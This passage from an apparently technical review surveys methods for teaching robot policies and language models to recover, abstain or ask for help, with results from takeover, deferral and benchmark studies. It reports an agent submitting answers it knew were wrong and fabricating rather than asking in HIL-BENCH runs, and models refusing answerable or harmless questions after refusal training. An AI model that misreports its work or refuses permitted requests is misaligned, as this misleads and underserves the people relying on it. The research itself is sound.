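Most recent work on takeovers uses them to teach recovery. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave operators two rules. First, after taking over, the operator moves the robot back to a situation covered by earlier demonstrations and then completes the current part of the task. Second, the episode ends there, because whatever followed would start from a situation the robot hadn't reached by itself.

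Returning to a familiar situation undoes progress, so an ordinary demonstration would rarely include it. Hu and colleagues examined 1% of the DROID dataset and found such a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes. They argue that going back is easier to learn than finishing from an awkward position. For example, a shirt can lie on the table in many acceptable ways before the robot inserts the hanger, but only a few positions count as inserted. Getting back to the start also gives the robot another try.

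On a real two-armed robot, the resulting policy hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on about five hours of data. Two earlier projects reported success rates of 75% with about 89 hours of data and roughly 64% with 116 hours. The robots, policies and set-ups differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the rules. In Hu and colleagues' comparison on this task, their method needed at most half as much data as collecting more full demonstrations did. It also did better than HG-DAgger on all their real-robot tasks.

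Policies from later rounds made more recovery attempts and succeeded more often. Hu and colleagues liken this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. But later policies had also learned from more data, which could have increased both attempts and success. Like other recordings of recoveries, the data include no examples of giving up.

*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues, 2025) tests simpler takeovers on a robot that scoops rice from one bowl into another. It compares policies trained on full demonstrations alone with policies trained on 20 full demonstrations plus takeovers, measuring how much rice each policy moved in 45 seconds.

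| Demonstrations | Full demonstrations only | With takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 19.8 g | 35.4 g |
| 60 | 41.0 g | 49.2 g |

The set of 60 with takeovers contained 46% less recorded time than the 60 full demonstrations, although this excludes the time an operator spent watching the robot. The difference at 40 demonstrations is more convincing than the difference at 60, which could be due to chance because each policy had ten trials and results varied widely between trials.

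Their interface also makes it hard to demonstrate a stop. The system records the operator only while they hold a trigger, so ordinary demonstrations leave out pauses. During a takeover, releasing the trigger returns control to the policy. An operator could record a stop only by holding the trigger and keeping still.

### Choosing which failure to ask about

If the worker has time for ten more demonstrations, using all ten on the same slipping flap would be a waste. In *DISEIL*, Khanal and colleagues look at a whole round of failures before calling the expert. For each failure, the system finds the first moment when the policy's loss stays high for several steps in a row. It describes that moment with six numbers, including the object's position, angle and distance from the gripper, then groups similar failures.

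The system then picks a severe failure from the largest groups, with a penalty for groups like those it has already dealt with. Language models write a request for a demonstration from a particular starting position. Before sending the request to the expert, the system checks that the robot can reach the position and that the current policy can't already solve the task from there.

With 20 added demonstrations, this method had the highest average success rate in all ten settings, including one tie, and beat the best alternative by an average of 2.8 percentage points. In the three settings also tested with other numbers of demonstrations, its lead was 9.1 points with ten and 2.9 with 20. Replacing the grouping with a rule that always picked the highest-loss failure lowered success by 4.4 percentage points, so the grouping seems to matter, although that test used few runs.

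The six numbers come from the simulator, which reports exact positions that a real robot would have to estimate. Khanal and colleagues also acknowledge that the system keeps no record of what the demonstrations already cover. It can't distinguish a case that nobody has demonstrated from one that the policy was trained on but failed to learn. Because the checks reject any starting position from which the task looks impossible, the system would never prompt the expert to show what to do with a carton that nobody should pack.

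### Using takeovers to teach deferral

None of these projects trains the policy to call for help at the moments when people took over. Those moments could be better examples of when to defer than the worker's own stops, because they involve cartons that seemed too hard for the arm rather than cartons that were too hard for the worker.

HG-DAgger comes closest to using them this way. Kelly and colleagues train several copies of the policy and compute the *doubt*

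$$d(o_t)=\|\operatorname{diag}(C_t)\|_2,$$

where $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the copies' outputs for observation $o_t$. The doubt is high when the copies disagree. They log it at each takeover and set a threshold $\tau$ at the average of the last quarter of the entries. Using recent entries is sensible, because a takeover label can go out of date. Once the arm has learned to handle a stiff flap, an old takeover would teach it to call for help unnecessarily.

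They used $\tau$ to assess the finished policy and left its use as an alarm to future work. An alarm set at $\tau$ would miss many of the takeovers used to calculate it. If the doubt at four takeovers was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, $\tau$ would be 0.5, and the alarm would not have gone off at the first two.

### Can an agent ask rarely and stay safe?

In experiments with takeovers, a team can usually reset the scene after a failure. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study mistakes that nobody can undo. In each of $T$ rounds, an agent meets a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks an expert, who shows what they would do. Let $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's *regret* is the expert's chance of getting through all the rounds safely minus its own:

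$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^*(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the expert's answers.

They first show that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the expert shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that, in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the expert would have avoided.

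Suppose a robot arm handles a million cartons, which come in 10,000 equally common kinds. Each kind needs one of two treatments, and knowing the right treatment for one kind doesn't help with the others. The wrong treatment starts a fire once in 40,000 cartons on average. If the arm asks the expert 1,000 times, it learns the right treatment for at most a tenth of the kinds. If it guesses on the rest, it gives the wrong treatment about 450,000 times, and its chance of finishing without a fire is about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000.

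Asking once about every kind would solve this example. But in the proof, the number of kinds can grow with $T$, and faster than the number of questions, so an agent that asks less and less often cannot ask about them all.

### Acting near known answers

The second result is positive and needs two assumptions. One is that the expert's policy belongs to a known set of candidates simple enough for ordinary online learning, where mistakes are never catastrophic. The other, *local generalisation*, is that what the expert does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For some constant $L$ and any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

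$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^*(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^*(x'))|\le L\|x-x'\|.$$

In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, the agent randomly draws a candidate policy to propose an action, giving more weight to policies that have agreed with the expert's past answers. It takes the action if the current situation is close enough to an earlier one in which it asked and the expert chose that same action. Otherwise it asks the expert and stores the answer. It also asks at random now and then to update the weights.

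Suppose the arm represents each carton by the depth of its dent. The worker has told it to pack a carton with a 2 mm dent and to set aside one with a 9 mm dent. The arm acts only when a carton's dent depth is within 1 mm of one of these two.

| New dent | Proposed action | Nearest answer with that action | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 mm | Pack | 2 mm, so 0.6 mm away | Packs |
| 5 mm | Pack | 2 mm, so 3 mm away | Asks |
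| 8.5 mm | Pack | 2 mm, so 6.5 mm away | Asks |
| 8.5 mm | Set aside | 9 mm, so 0.5 mm away | Sets aside |

The arm may set aside the carton with the 8.5 mm dent but has to ask before packing it. An ordinary novelty score would treat that dent as familiar whichever action the arm was about to take. If $L$ is 0.001 per millimetre, packing the carton with the 2.6 mm dent adds at most 0.0006 to the risk, even if the worker would have set it aside.

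The learnable set of candidates limits how often the agent departs from what the expert would do, and the distance rule limits the danger of each departure. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent uses a smaller distance for larger $T$, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks a question approach zero as $T$ grows.

That result covers only avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to an agent that also has to do its job well, where actions can permanently change which situations come next and nobody resets the scene. The new measure compares the agent's total reward with the expert's when both start from the same place and act separately. The agent's average shortfall per step approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

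But the share of steps on which the learner asks the expert can shrink very slowly. In the 2025 bound, it is proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring the constants, the bound after a million steps is about 3% with one feature, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. If each pixel of a camera image counts as a feature, $n$ is in the many thousands.

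These figures are upper limits, and the agent in the theorem starts with no data. Plaut and colleagues expect an initial set of demonstrations to reduce the number of questions considerably. But routine demonstrations would mostly reduce questions about routine cases.

### A meaningful distance and a competent expert

The guarantee depends on measuring the distance between situations in a way that reflects danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would be misleading. The agent must measure exactly how far a new situation is from the nearest one whose answer it knows, though it doesn't need to be able to describe every situation. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists.

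The theorems also assume that the agent observes everything relevant. An undamaged carton and one with a hidden tear look identical to the arm, so the distance between them is zero. Once the worker has said to pack the undamaged one, the arm may pack the torn one without asking.

Regret compares the agent's performance with the expert's, so the guarantee is nearly useless if the expert is careless. An expert with a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe in each round has about a 0.005% chance of getting through a million rounds without one, and an agent that does equally badly has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that it may be better to avoid applications that lack an almost perfectly safe expert.

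Real experts can fall short of what the theorems assume. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, people's corrections during takeovers were worse than their ordinary demonstrations, perhaps because they had to start from positions they hadn't chosen. The corrections also often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. The theorems assume a single expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, so two competent workers with different habits could break that assumption.

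Finally, the expert has to answer before the agent acts. A packing arm can stop and wait, but a car in fast traffic can't. If no expert is on shift, the algorithm gives the agent no other option.

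## Constructing the missing cases

A team can collect hard cases from takeovers only when the arm runs into them while somebody is watching. The team can also create hard cases by nudging the arm off course during a demonstration, cutting a carton open, or changing the label on an existing example to "call someone".

Each constructed example needs a situation and a label. Situations that require recovery are easy to create, but someone has to work out the way back to write the label. The difficulty in teaching deferral is knowing which situations call for it, since the label is easy to write.

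### Nudging the expert off course

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to experts' commands so that they have to demonstrate recoveries. If the noise pushes the arm too far left, the expert steers it back. The training data pairs each situation with the action the expert intended, so the robot learns the correction and not the noise.

The noise should resemble the imitator's own errors. After a first batch of demonstrations, the team trains a policy $\hat\pi$ and compares it with the expert $\pi^*$ over the $T$ steps of a task:

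$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)^\top\right].$$

This matrix records how large the policy's errors are in each direction. If the arm errs mostly sideways, the noise pushes it mostly sideways. A policy tends to make larger errors once it leaves the expert's path, so the team multiplies the matrix by a constant before using it to generate noise for the remaining demonstrations.

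Four people used this method to teach a Toyota robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. With 40 demonstrations from each person, the robot succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 49% for plain cloning. Raising the constant from three to six lowered success to 72%, perhaps because so much noise made it hard to demonstrate well.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) did something similar without any new driving. Their network's input is a drawing of the road from above, which a program can easily edit. The program shifts the midpoint of a recorded stretch of driving by up to half a metre along each axis and turns the car there by up to 60 degrees. It then fits a smooth path through the original start, the new midpoint and the original end, so the second half shows how to get back to the recorded route.

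Some of these paths hit other cars or leave the road. Bansal and colleagues kept them as examples of what to avoid and added penalties for overlapping with an object or the roadside. They also switched off the imitation loss on a random half of the examples so that the network wouldn't just copy the bad driving.

In 20 simulated scenarios, the car approached a bend off-centre and at an angle. The cloned policy recovered in none of them, a policy that also learned from the edited paths recovered in half, and the full system recovered in all 20. But the full system's predictions were less accurate than the cloned policy's on recordings of ordinary expert driving.

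Like recorded recoveries, the examples from both methods never show a justified decision to give up.

### Crashes as warnings

Failed runs show which situations are dangerous, but their actions are bad examples to copy. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses failed runs only to estimate how promising each action is. The researchers ran an existing policy in a simulated room and kept 200,000 steps, 90% from successful runs and 10% from runs that ended in a collision.

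Their method first learns $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$, a benchmark for that situation. Both estimates draw on successes and crashes. The policy then learns from the successful runs $D_{\text{exp}}$ alone, by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_{\text{exp}}}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\right].$$

This method is behaviour cloning with a weight on each action. With $\beta=1$, an action one point better than the benchmark gets a weight of 2.7, and one a point worse gets 0.37. A successful run that squeezed past a table leg counts for less if similar manoeuvres led to crashes elsewhere.

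| Training method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning of successes | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Weighted cloning, no crashes | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Weighted cloning, crashes used throughout | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Weighted cloning, crashes used only for the estimates | 85.3% | 10.9% |

Treating crashes like any other data made the robot less safe. Using them only for the estimates reduced collisions by 1.4 percentage points compared with leaving them out, a small gain, since results varied by about two or three points between trials. The robot also learned only to keep its distance, and it has no way to ask for help when every route looks bad.

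### Holding still on purpose

Jang and colleagues' robot learned not to move when its instruction was blank, but it still attempted impossible tasks. An obvious next step is to construct impossible instructions too, and pair each with a possible one in the same scene.

The pairing matters because a robot policy can learn to ignore its instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of runs across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them. The scene usually made the task obvious. If impossible instructions came only with half-empty tables, a policy could learn to hold still whenever a table looked half-empty. Pairs prevent this shortcut but don't guarantee good judgement, as the navigators' weak verdicts in *VLN-NF* show.

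A robot may also need to stop partway through a task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested policies trained with several existing methods not to perform a particular task. Some never turned on a forbidden stove when they started from the beginning, but turned it on every time when they took over from the original policy midway. Others left a forbidden task unfinished by dropping the bottle they were holding.

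Their remedy rewrites the labels in every demonstration of the forbidden task, from the first step to the last. Each label covers a short sequence of $H$ actions, and each action has $d$ numbers, the last of which controls the gripper. The new label is

$$\bar A_{k,j}=\begin{cases}h_j & \text{for } j<d,\\ A_{1,d} & \text{for } j=d,\end{cases}\qquad k=1,\dots,H,$$

where $h$ is the command for no arm movement and $A_{1,d}$ is the original gripper command at the start of the sequence. A robot that is holding a bottle keeps holding it. Before training, the researchers run a scripted hold to check that keeping still is actually safe. Training then gives equal weight to these examples and to ordinary demonstrations of the permitted tasks.

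After a takeover, the original policy completed the forbidden tasks 99.7% of the time and the retrained ones 1.3% of the time, with no drops or other physical incidents. Removing either part of the training data on two groups of tasks showed what each contributed:

| Training data | Forbidden task completed | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Holding and permitted tasks | 3.4% and 0.3% | 96.9% and 93.1% |
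| Permitted tasks only | 99.7% and 100% | 98.3% and 96.7% |
| Holding only | 0% and 0.3% | 0% and 0% |

This is strong evidence that the constructed labels caused the robot to stop, and that without ordinary examples it would stop on every task. But the forbidden task was the same in training and testing, so the policy learned that one task was off limits, which is much easier than judging whether an unfamiliar instruction makes sense.

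### Relabelling what the model gets wrong

With language models, a team can find out which cases are too hard by asking the model. *Refusal-aware tuning* does this in four steps:

1. Put each training question to the model.
2. Compare its response with the correct answer.
3. Keep the correct answer as the label if the model got it right, and otherwise write a label that expresses doubt or declines.
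4. Fine-tune the model on the new labels.

*R-Tuning* (2023) is an early example. Its main version keeps every correct answer and adds a statement of whether the model is sure, so training still includes the facts the model got wrong. For questions the model got wrong, a variant replaces the answer with a refusal. On sets of unanswerable questions, this variant refused far more often than ordinarily fine-tuned models. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), more recent methods select or weight examples partly by their effect on training.

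The test measures the learner's own mistakes, so the labels reflect the learner's limits and not the expert's. The packing arm could learn the same way if it attempted each recorded carton in a simulator and the team relabelled its failures as calls for help. Kang and colleagues showed why the test is necessary when they placed "I don't know" labels at random.

Like takeover labels, these labels go out of date as the learner changes. Suppose a model fails 400 of 1,000 training questions, and its successor fails 250, including 240 of the original 400. A team that reuses the old labels would teach the new model to decline 160 questions it can answer and to attempt ten that it can't. Fine-tuning can itself change which questions a model can answer, so even fresh labels may be slightly wrong by the end of training. Repeating the test is easy for trivia questions, but harder for an arm that has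 to drop real cartons.

### Errors that look like knowledge from the inside

Refusal-aware tuning also needs a signal in the model's processing that separates the questions it gets wrong from those it gets right. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found a class of errors for which this signal is weak.

They gave the model incomplete statements such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model that answers "Chicago" is wrong, but it is drawing on a real association between Obama and Chicago. If it names a city for somebody it knows nothing about, no such association is involved. To tell these errors apart, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If $P$ and $P_{\text{blocked}}$ are the predictions before and after, a wrong answer is an *associated hallucination* when

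$$\mathrm{JS}(P,P_{\text{blocked}})>\overline{\mathrm{JS}}_{\text{correct}}.$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The right-hand side is its average over the model's correct answers. All other wrong answers are *unassociated*.

By this definition, 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors were associated, rising to about 29% for the most popular group of subjects. A classifier that read the model's internal state distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC was only 0.69 for associated errors.

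Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced one type of error, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. But it refused questions that led to associated errors about as often (28%) as questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

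Training directly on associated errors raised the model's refusal rate for them to only 33%. The model had 1,000 relevant examples, so a shortage of labels probably doesn't explain the low rate. Cheang and colleagues argue that the model's internal states for these errors overlap too much with those for correct answers, and vary too much, to reveal a common pattern. The experiments covered short factual statements and two fairly small models, so larger models that reason before answering might better separate these errors from correct answers.

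### Changing 2.5% of the answers

Luo and colleagues tested how far a small number of rewritten answers can change a model's tendency to abstain. They started with 64,000 fine-tuning examples and scored each by its estimated influence on abstention:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta).$$

Here $f$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to abstaining responses on 300 separate questions, $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ is the loss on example $z$, and $H$ describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A positive score means giving the example slightly more weight should make the model abstain more.

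The researchers selected either the 1,600 highest-scoring or the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, 2.5% of the data. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and replaced the answers with either general refusals or statements of willingness to help. Each time, they retrained the model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

Deleting or doubling the examples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting worked both ways: refusals made all four models abstain more, and compliant answers made them abstain less. With refusals, the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained was:

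| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest scores rewritten | Lowest scores rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The choice of examples matters, since rewriting random ones had much less effect. This is probably because many of the selected questions were unanswerable or nearly so, and some had originally received confident answers.

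Needless abstentions also became more common. When the lowest-scoring examples were rewritten, the share of the largest model's abstentions that were justified fell from 77.0% to 67.7%. The reported figures imply that the share of answerable questions it declined rose from about 11% to about 25%. Its overall accuracy at deciding whether to abstain barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%, because the new mistakes cancelled out the gains. The examples were rewritten without regard to whether the model knew the answer, which may explain some of the needless abstentions.

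The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. On one test of harmful prompts, the largest model's safety score rose from 79.2% to 88.0% with the high-scoring examples rewritten as refusals, but fell to 33.4% with compliant answers instead. The refusals also lowered its score on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, from 51.6% to 25.2%. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to over-refusal. However, the compliant answers lowered the XSTest score by the same amount, so the score evidently doesn't measure over-refusal alone.

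### How many cases to construct

In Luo and colleagues' tests, rewriting 1.25% of the data was enough to change abstention, and rewriting 2.5% or 5% generally changed it more. More examples don't always help. In the earlier experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 1,000 refusals restored no more safety than adding 250. Wang and colleagues limited crashes to 1.5% of the data used for their value estimates to keep the robot from becoming too cautious, and Bansal and colleagues gave edited paths a tenth of the normal weight.

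The right number of cases to add depends on how clearly the hard cases stand out. In the earlier example, eight of the 800 cartons with a dark line have torn bases, and the other 792 have a harmless printed line. If the team adds 800 torn cartons that look the same, stopping is the correct action for 808 of the 1,600 lined cartons in the data. A policy that takes the most probable action will then stop for every line. In use, 99% of those stops will be needless, because tears are still as rare as before. If the torn cartons had an unmistakable cue, adding 800 of them would do little harm.

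A team that knows how much it has inflated the number of hard cases can correct for this. Here torn cartons are 101 times as common in the data as they should be, so

$$\text{odds in use}=\frac{\text{odds in training}}{101}=\frac{808/792}{101}\approx 0.01.$$

The chance that a lined carton is torn is therefore still about 1%, and the team can weigh that against the downside of asking. The correction works only if the policy's probabilities are reliable and the constructed tears resemble real ones.

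### The boundary or the look of the examples

If the team makes its torn cartons with a knife, the arm may learn to stop for straight cuts but keep packing cartons with ragged tears. The risk is greatest when a program generates all the examples in the same few ways.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually direct test in *AVERT-VLN*. They trained a monitor to judge whether a robot following route instructions had got lost. The training data included 40,000 normal runs and 20,000 wrong turns, which they made by sending a simulated robot towards the wrong room or object, or by keeping it searching when its goal was in view. They then tested the monitor on recordings of people who had tried to follow route instructions and failed. They paired each of the 1,095 moments when somebody was lost with a matching moment from a correct run.

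The trained monitor recognised 63.4% of the lost moments, up from 29.0% before training. But only 56.1% of its alarms were correct, almost the same as before, when guessing would have achieved 50%. These figures imply that it also raised an alarm at about half of the normal moments, up from 23%. Training mostly made it raise alarms more often, and made it only slightly better at distinguishing lost moments from normal ones. The task itself may be part of the difficulty, since a single moment can be ambiguous even to a person.

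Allowing the monitor to call a human raised the success rates of three navigation systems by 7 to 15 percentage points on one benchmark. The gain is useful, but it is weak evidence that the monitor calls at the right times, because a monitor that calls often will also get help when it happens to be needed.

Other constructed examples have had similarly narrow effects. Luo and colleagues mainly targeted questions with unknown answers or false premises, and abstention improved most on those. On questions with missing context, rewriting the selected examples was often less effective than rewriting random ones. Cheang and colleagues' model learned to refuse one type of error but not the other.

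A team can check whether its learner stops for the supposed reason by changing only that reason. Bansal and colleagues ran 20 scenarios with and without a stop sign, and their car behaved correctly in all 20. For the packing arm, the test set should include real tears that nobody made with a knife. The training set should also include cartons with harmless knife marks that the worker packs as usual, so that a straight cut alone no longer predicts a stop.

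## Training deferral by its consequences

Constructed examples require someone to decide in advance which cases the system should stop on. A team can instead let the system choose, score the result, and train the system towards higher scores. It then learns to defer when deferring scores better than going ahead, even if no expert in the demonstrations ever deferred.

### The scores set a threshold

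Say a right answer scores 1, deferring scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-L$. If the system has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of $p-L(1-p)$. That is better than deferring when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With $L=4$, the value Kang and colleagues used in their reward experiments, the system should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. With $L=1$, the threshold is 50%. With $L=0$, as in an exam scored only on right answers, it should always guess.

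This rule gives every deferral the same value, however good the helper is. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses a small language model that can hand its work to a stronger but fallible one. If $q$ is the chance that the helper is right, $\gamma$ the cost of handing over and $L$ the cost of a wrong final answer, then a model that has finished its work should hand over when its own chance of being right is below

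$$q-\frac{\gamma}{L}.$$

In the earlier packing example, the arm asked the worker once its chance of a mistake passed 2%, on the assumption that the worker was always right. If the worker is right only 95% of the time, the arm should ask only once that chance passes 7%.

These thresholds apply to the true chance of being right, but a system has only an estimate. Shaikh proves a limit on the extra loss from bad handovers that depends on how far the estimates are from the truth, and concludes that better estimates matter more than a cleverer decision rule. If the arm estimates a 97% chance of success with torn cartons but actually succeeds with 30% of them, setting $L=4$ won't stop it from trying them. Raising $L$ to 40 would, but the arm would then also refuse every sound carton for which its estimate was 97%.

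### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains the predictor and the deferral rule together. Madras and colleagues (2018) developed the approach in *Predict Responsibly*, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) extended it in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. In its basic form, the system tries to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(1-r_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i)\neq y_i\}+r_i\big(\mathbf{1}\{m_i\neq y_i\}+c\big)\Big].$$

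For case $x_i$, the predictor answers $h(x_i)$, the expert answers $m_i$, and the correct answer is $y_i$. If the system defers, $r_i=1$ and its loss is $\mathbf{1}\{m_i \neq y_i\} + c$, where $c$ is a penalty for deferring. Otherwise, its loss is $\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i) \neq y_i\}$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right.

Training the predictor and the deferral rule together lets the predictor neglect cases that the expert handles well and concentrate on those the expert handles badly. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analyses the benefit of this over training the predictor for the best average accuracy.

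The formula needs both $m_i$ and $y_i$ for every case, but ordinary demonstrations supply only $m_i$. Behaviour cloning treats the expert's action as correct, so $m_i=y_i$ and the expert never appears to make a mistake. To get $y_i$, a team has to find out separately how each case turned out.

Missing hard cases make this worse. In the earlier example, a success filter deleted the worker's four handovers of torn cartons from the record. A system trained on that record to decide when to defer would learn that this worker always succeeds with torn cartons, so it would have no reason to call a specialist instead, even if it could. If the record contains no torn cartons at all, the sum has no term for them.

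When an expert has labelled only part of the data, Mozannar and Sontag train a second model on that part to predict when the expert errs, then use its predictions to fill in the rest. Their simulated expert, based on crowdworkers who labelled small images, was right on 97.8% of horses and 91.0% of cats. If the labelled part contained horses but no cats, the second model could easily predict an error rate of about 2% for cats too, when the true rate is 9%. Charusaie and colleagues reduce the number of expert answers needed by choosing which cases to ask about, but they can choose only from cases somebody has collected.

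Newer methods still depend on such records. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose both an expert and the information that expert should receive. Some of that information can be missing from the training records, but every labelled record must show whether one particular expert succeeded.

### Gaps that appear during the work

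A simulated expert can answer as many questions as training requires. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), includes one for 300 tasks. Half involve repairing software, and half involve translating English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

People edited each task to include three to five *blockers*, which are gaps that prevent the agent from finishing correctly. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The answer to a blocker can't appear anywhere in the files and must be too specific to guess. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model did well when given all the answers.

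Many blockers become apparent only after the agent starts work. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database, and 11% when it had only the task description and the tool for asking questions.

That tool sends each question to a language model that has the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the missing answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". The quality of its questions is measured by *Ask-F1*:

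$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of its questions that are relevant and $R$ is the share of blockers it resolves. An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, has $R=80\%$ and $P=8\%$, for an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts (pass@3), first with all the missing information and then with the tool.

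| Domain and model | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, ask tool | Blockers resolved | Relevant questions | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
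| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The pass rates understate how good the models were at asking, because a single unresolved blocker fails a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would do so at least once 36% of the time, which is close to Opus 4.6's 39.3% on SQL.

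A model that noticed a problem didn't always ask about it. Trinh and colleagues had another model classify the failed runs. In 20 of its failed SQL runs, Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made something up even though it could have asked a question. In eight of these, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway.

Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT-5.4. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, where Opus 4.6 did worse overall. The ranking also can't show why scores improved. The cause could be training on when to ask, greater general ability or practice on the 200 public tasks.

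Some of the shortfall came from how people set up the agents. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) changed only the instructions and tools of commercial coding agents. Pass@3 rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code, running Opus 4.7. Codex, at least, already had much of the missing skill. It did best when told that it must ask and would fail otherwise.

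### Rewarding good questions

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. No part of the reward depended on solving the task.

The threshold calculation shows how strongly this encourages asking. In a task with four blockers, a question that uncovers a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of a point at the end, or 0.55. If $p$ is the chance that a question is relevant, asking pays when

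$$0.55p>0.1(1-p),$$

or when $p$ is above about 15%. A model that asked whenever this condition held could waste a colleague's time with more than five questions in six.

They trained one version on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks from each domain. The chart of results in *HIL-BENCH* gives these scores:

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before training | Ask-F1, trained on the other domain | Ask-F1, trained on the same domain | Pass@3 before, and after same-domain training |
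|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11%, 24% |
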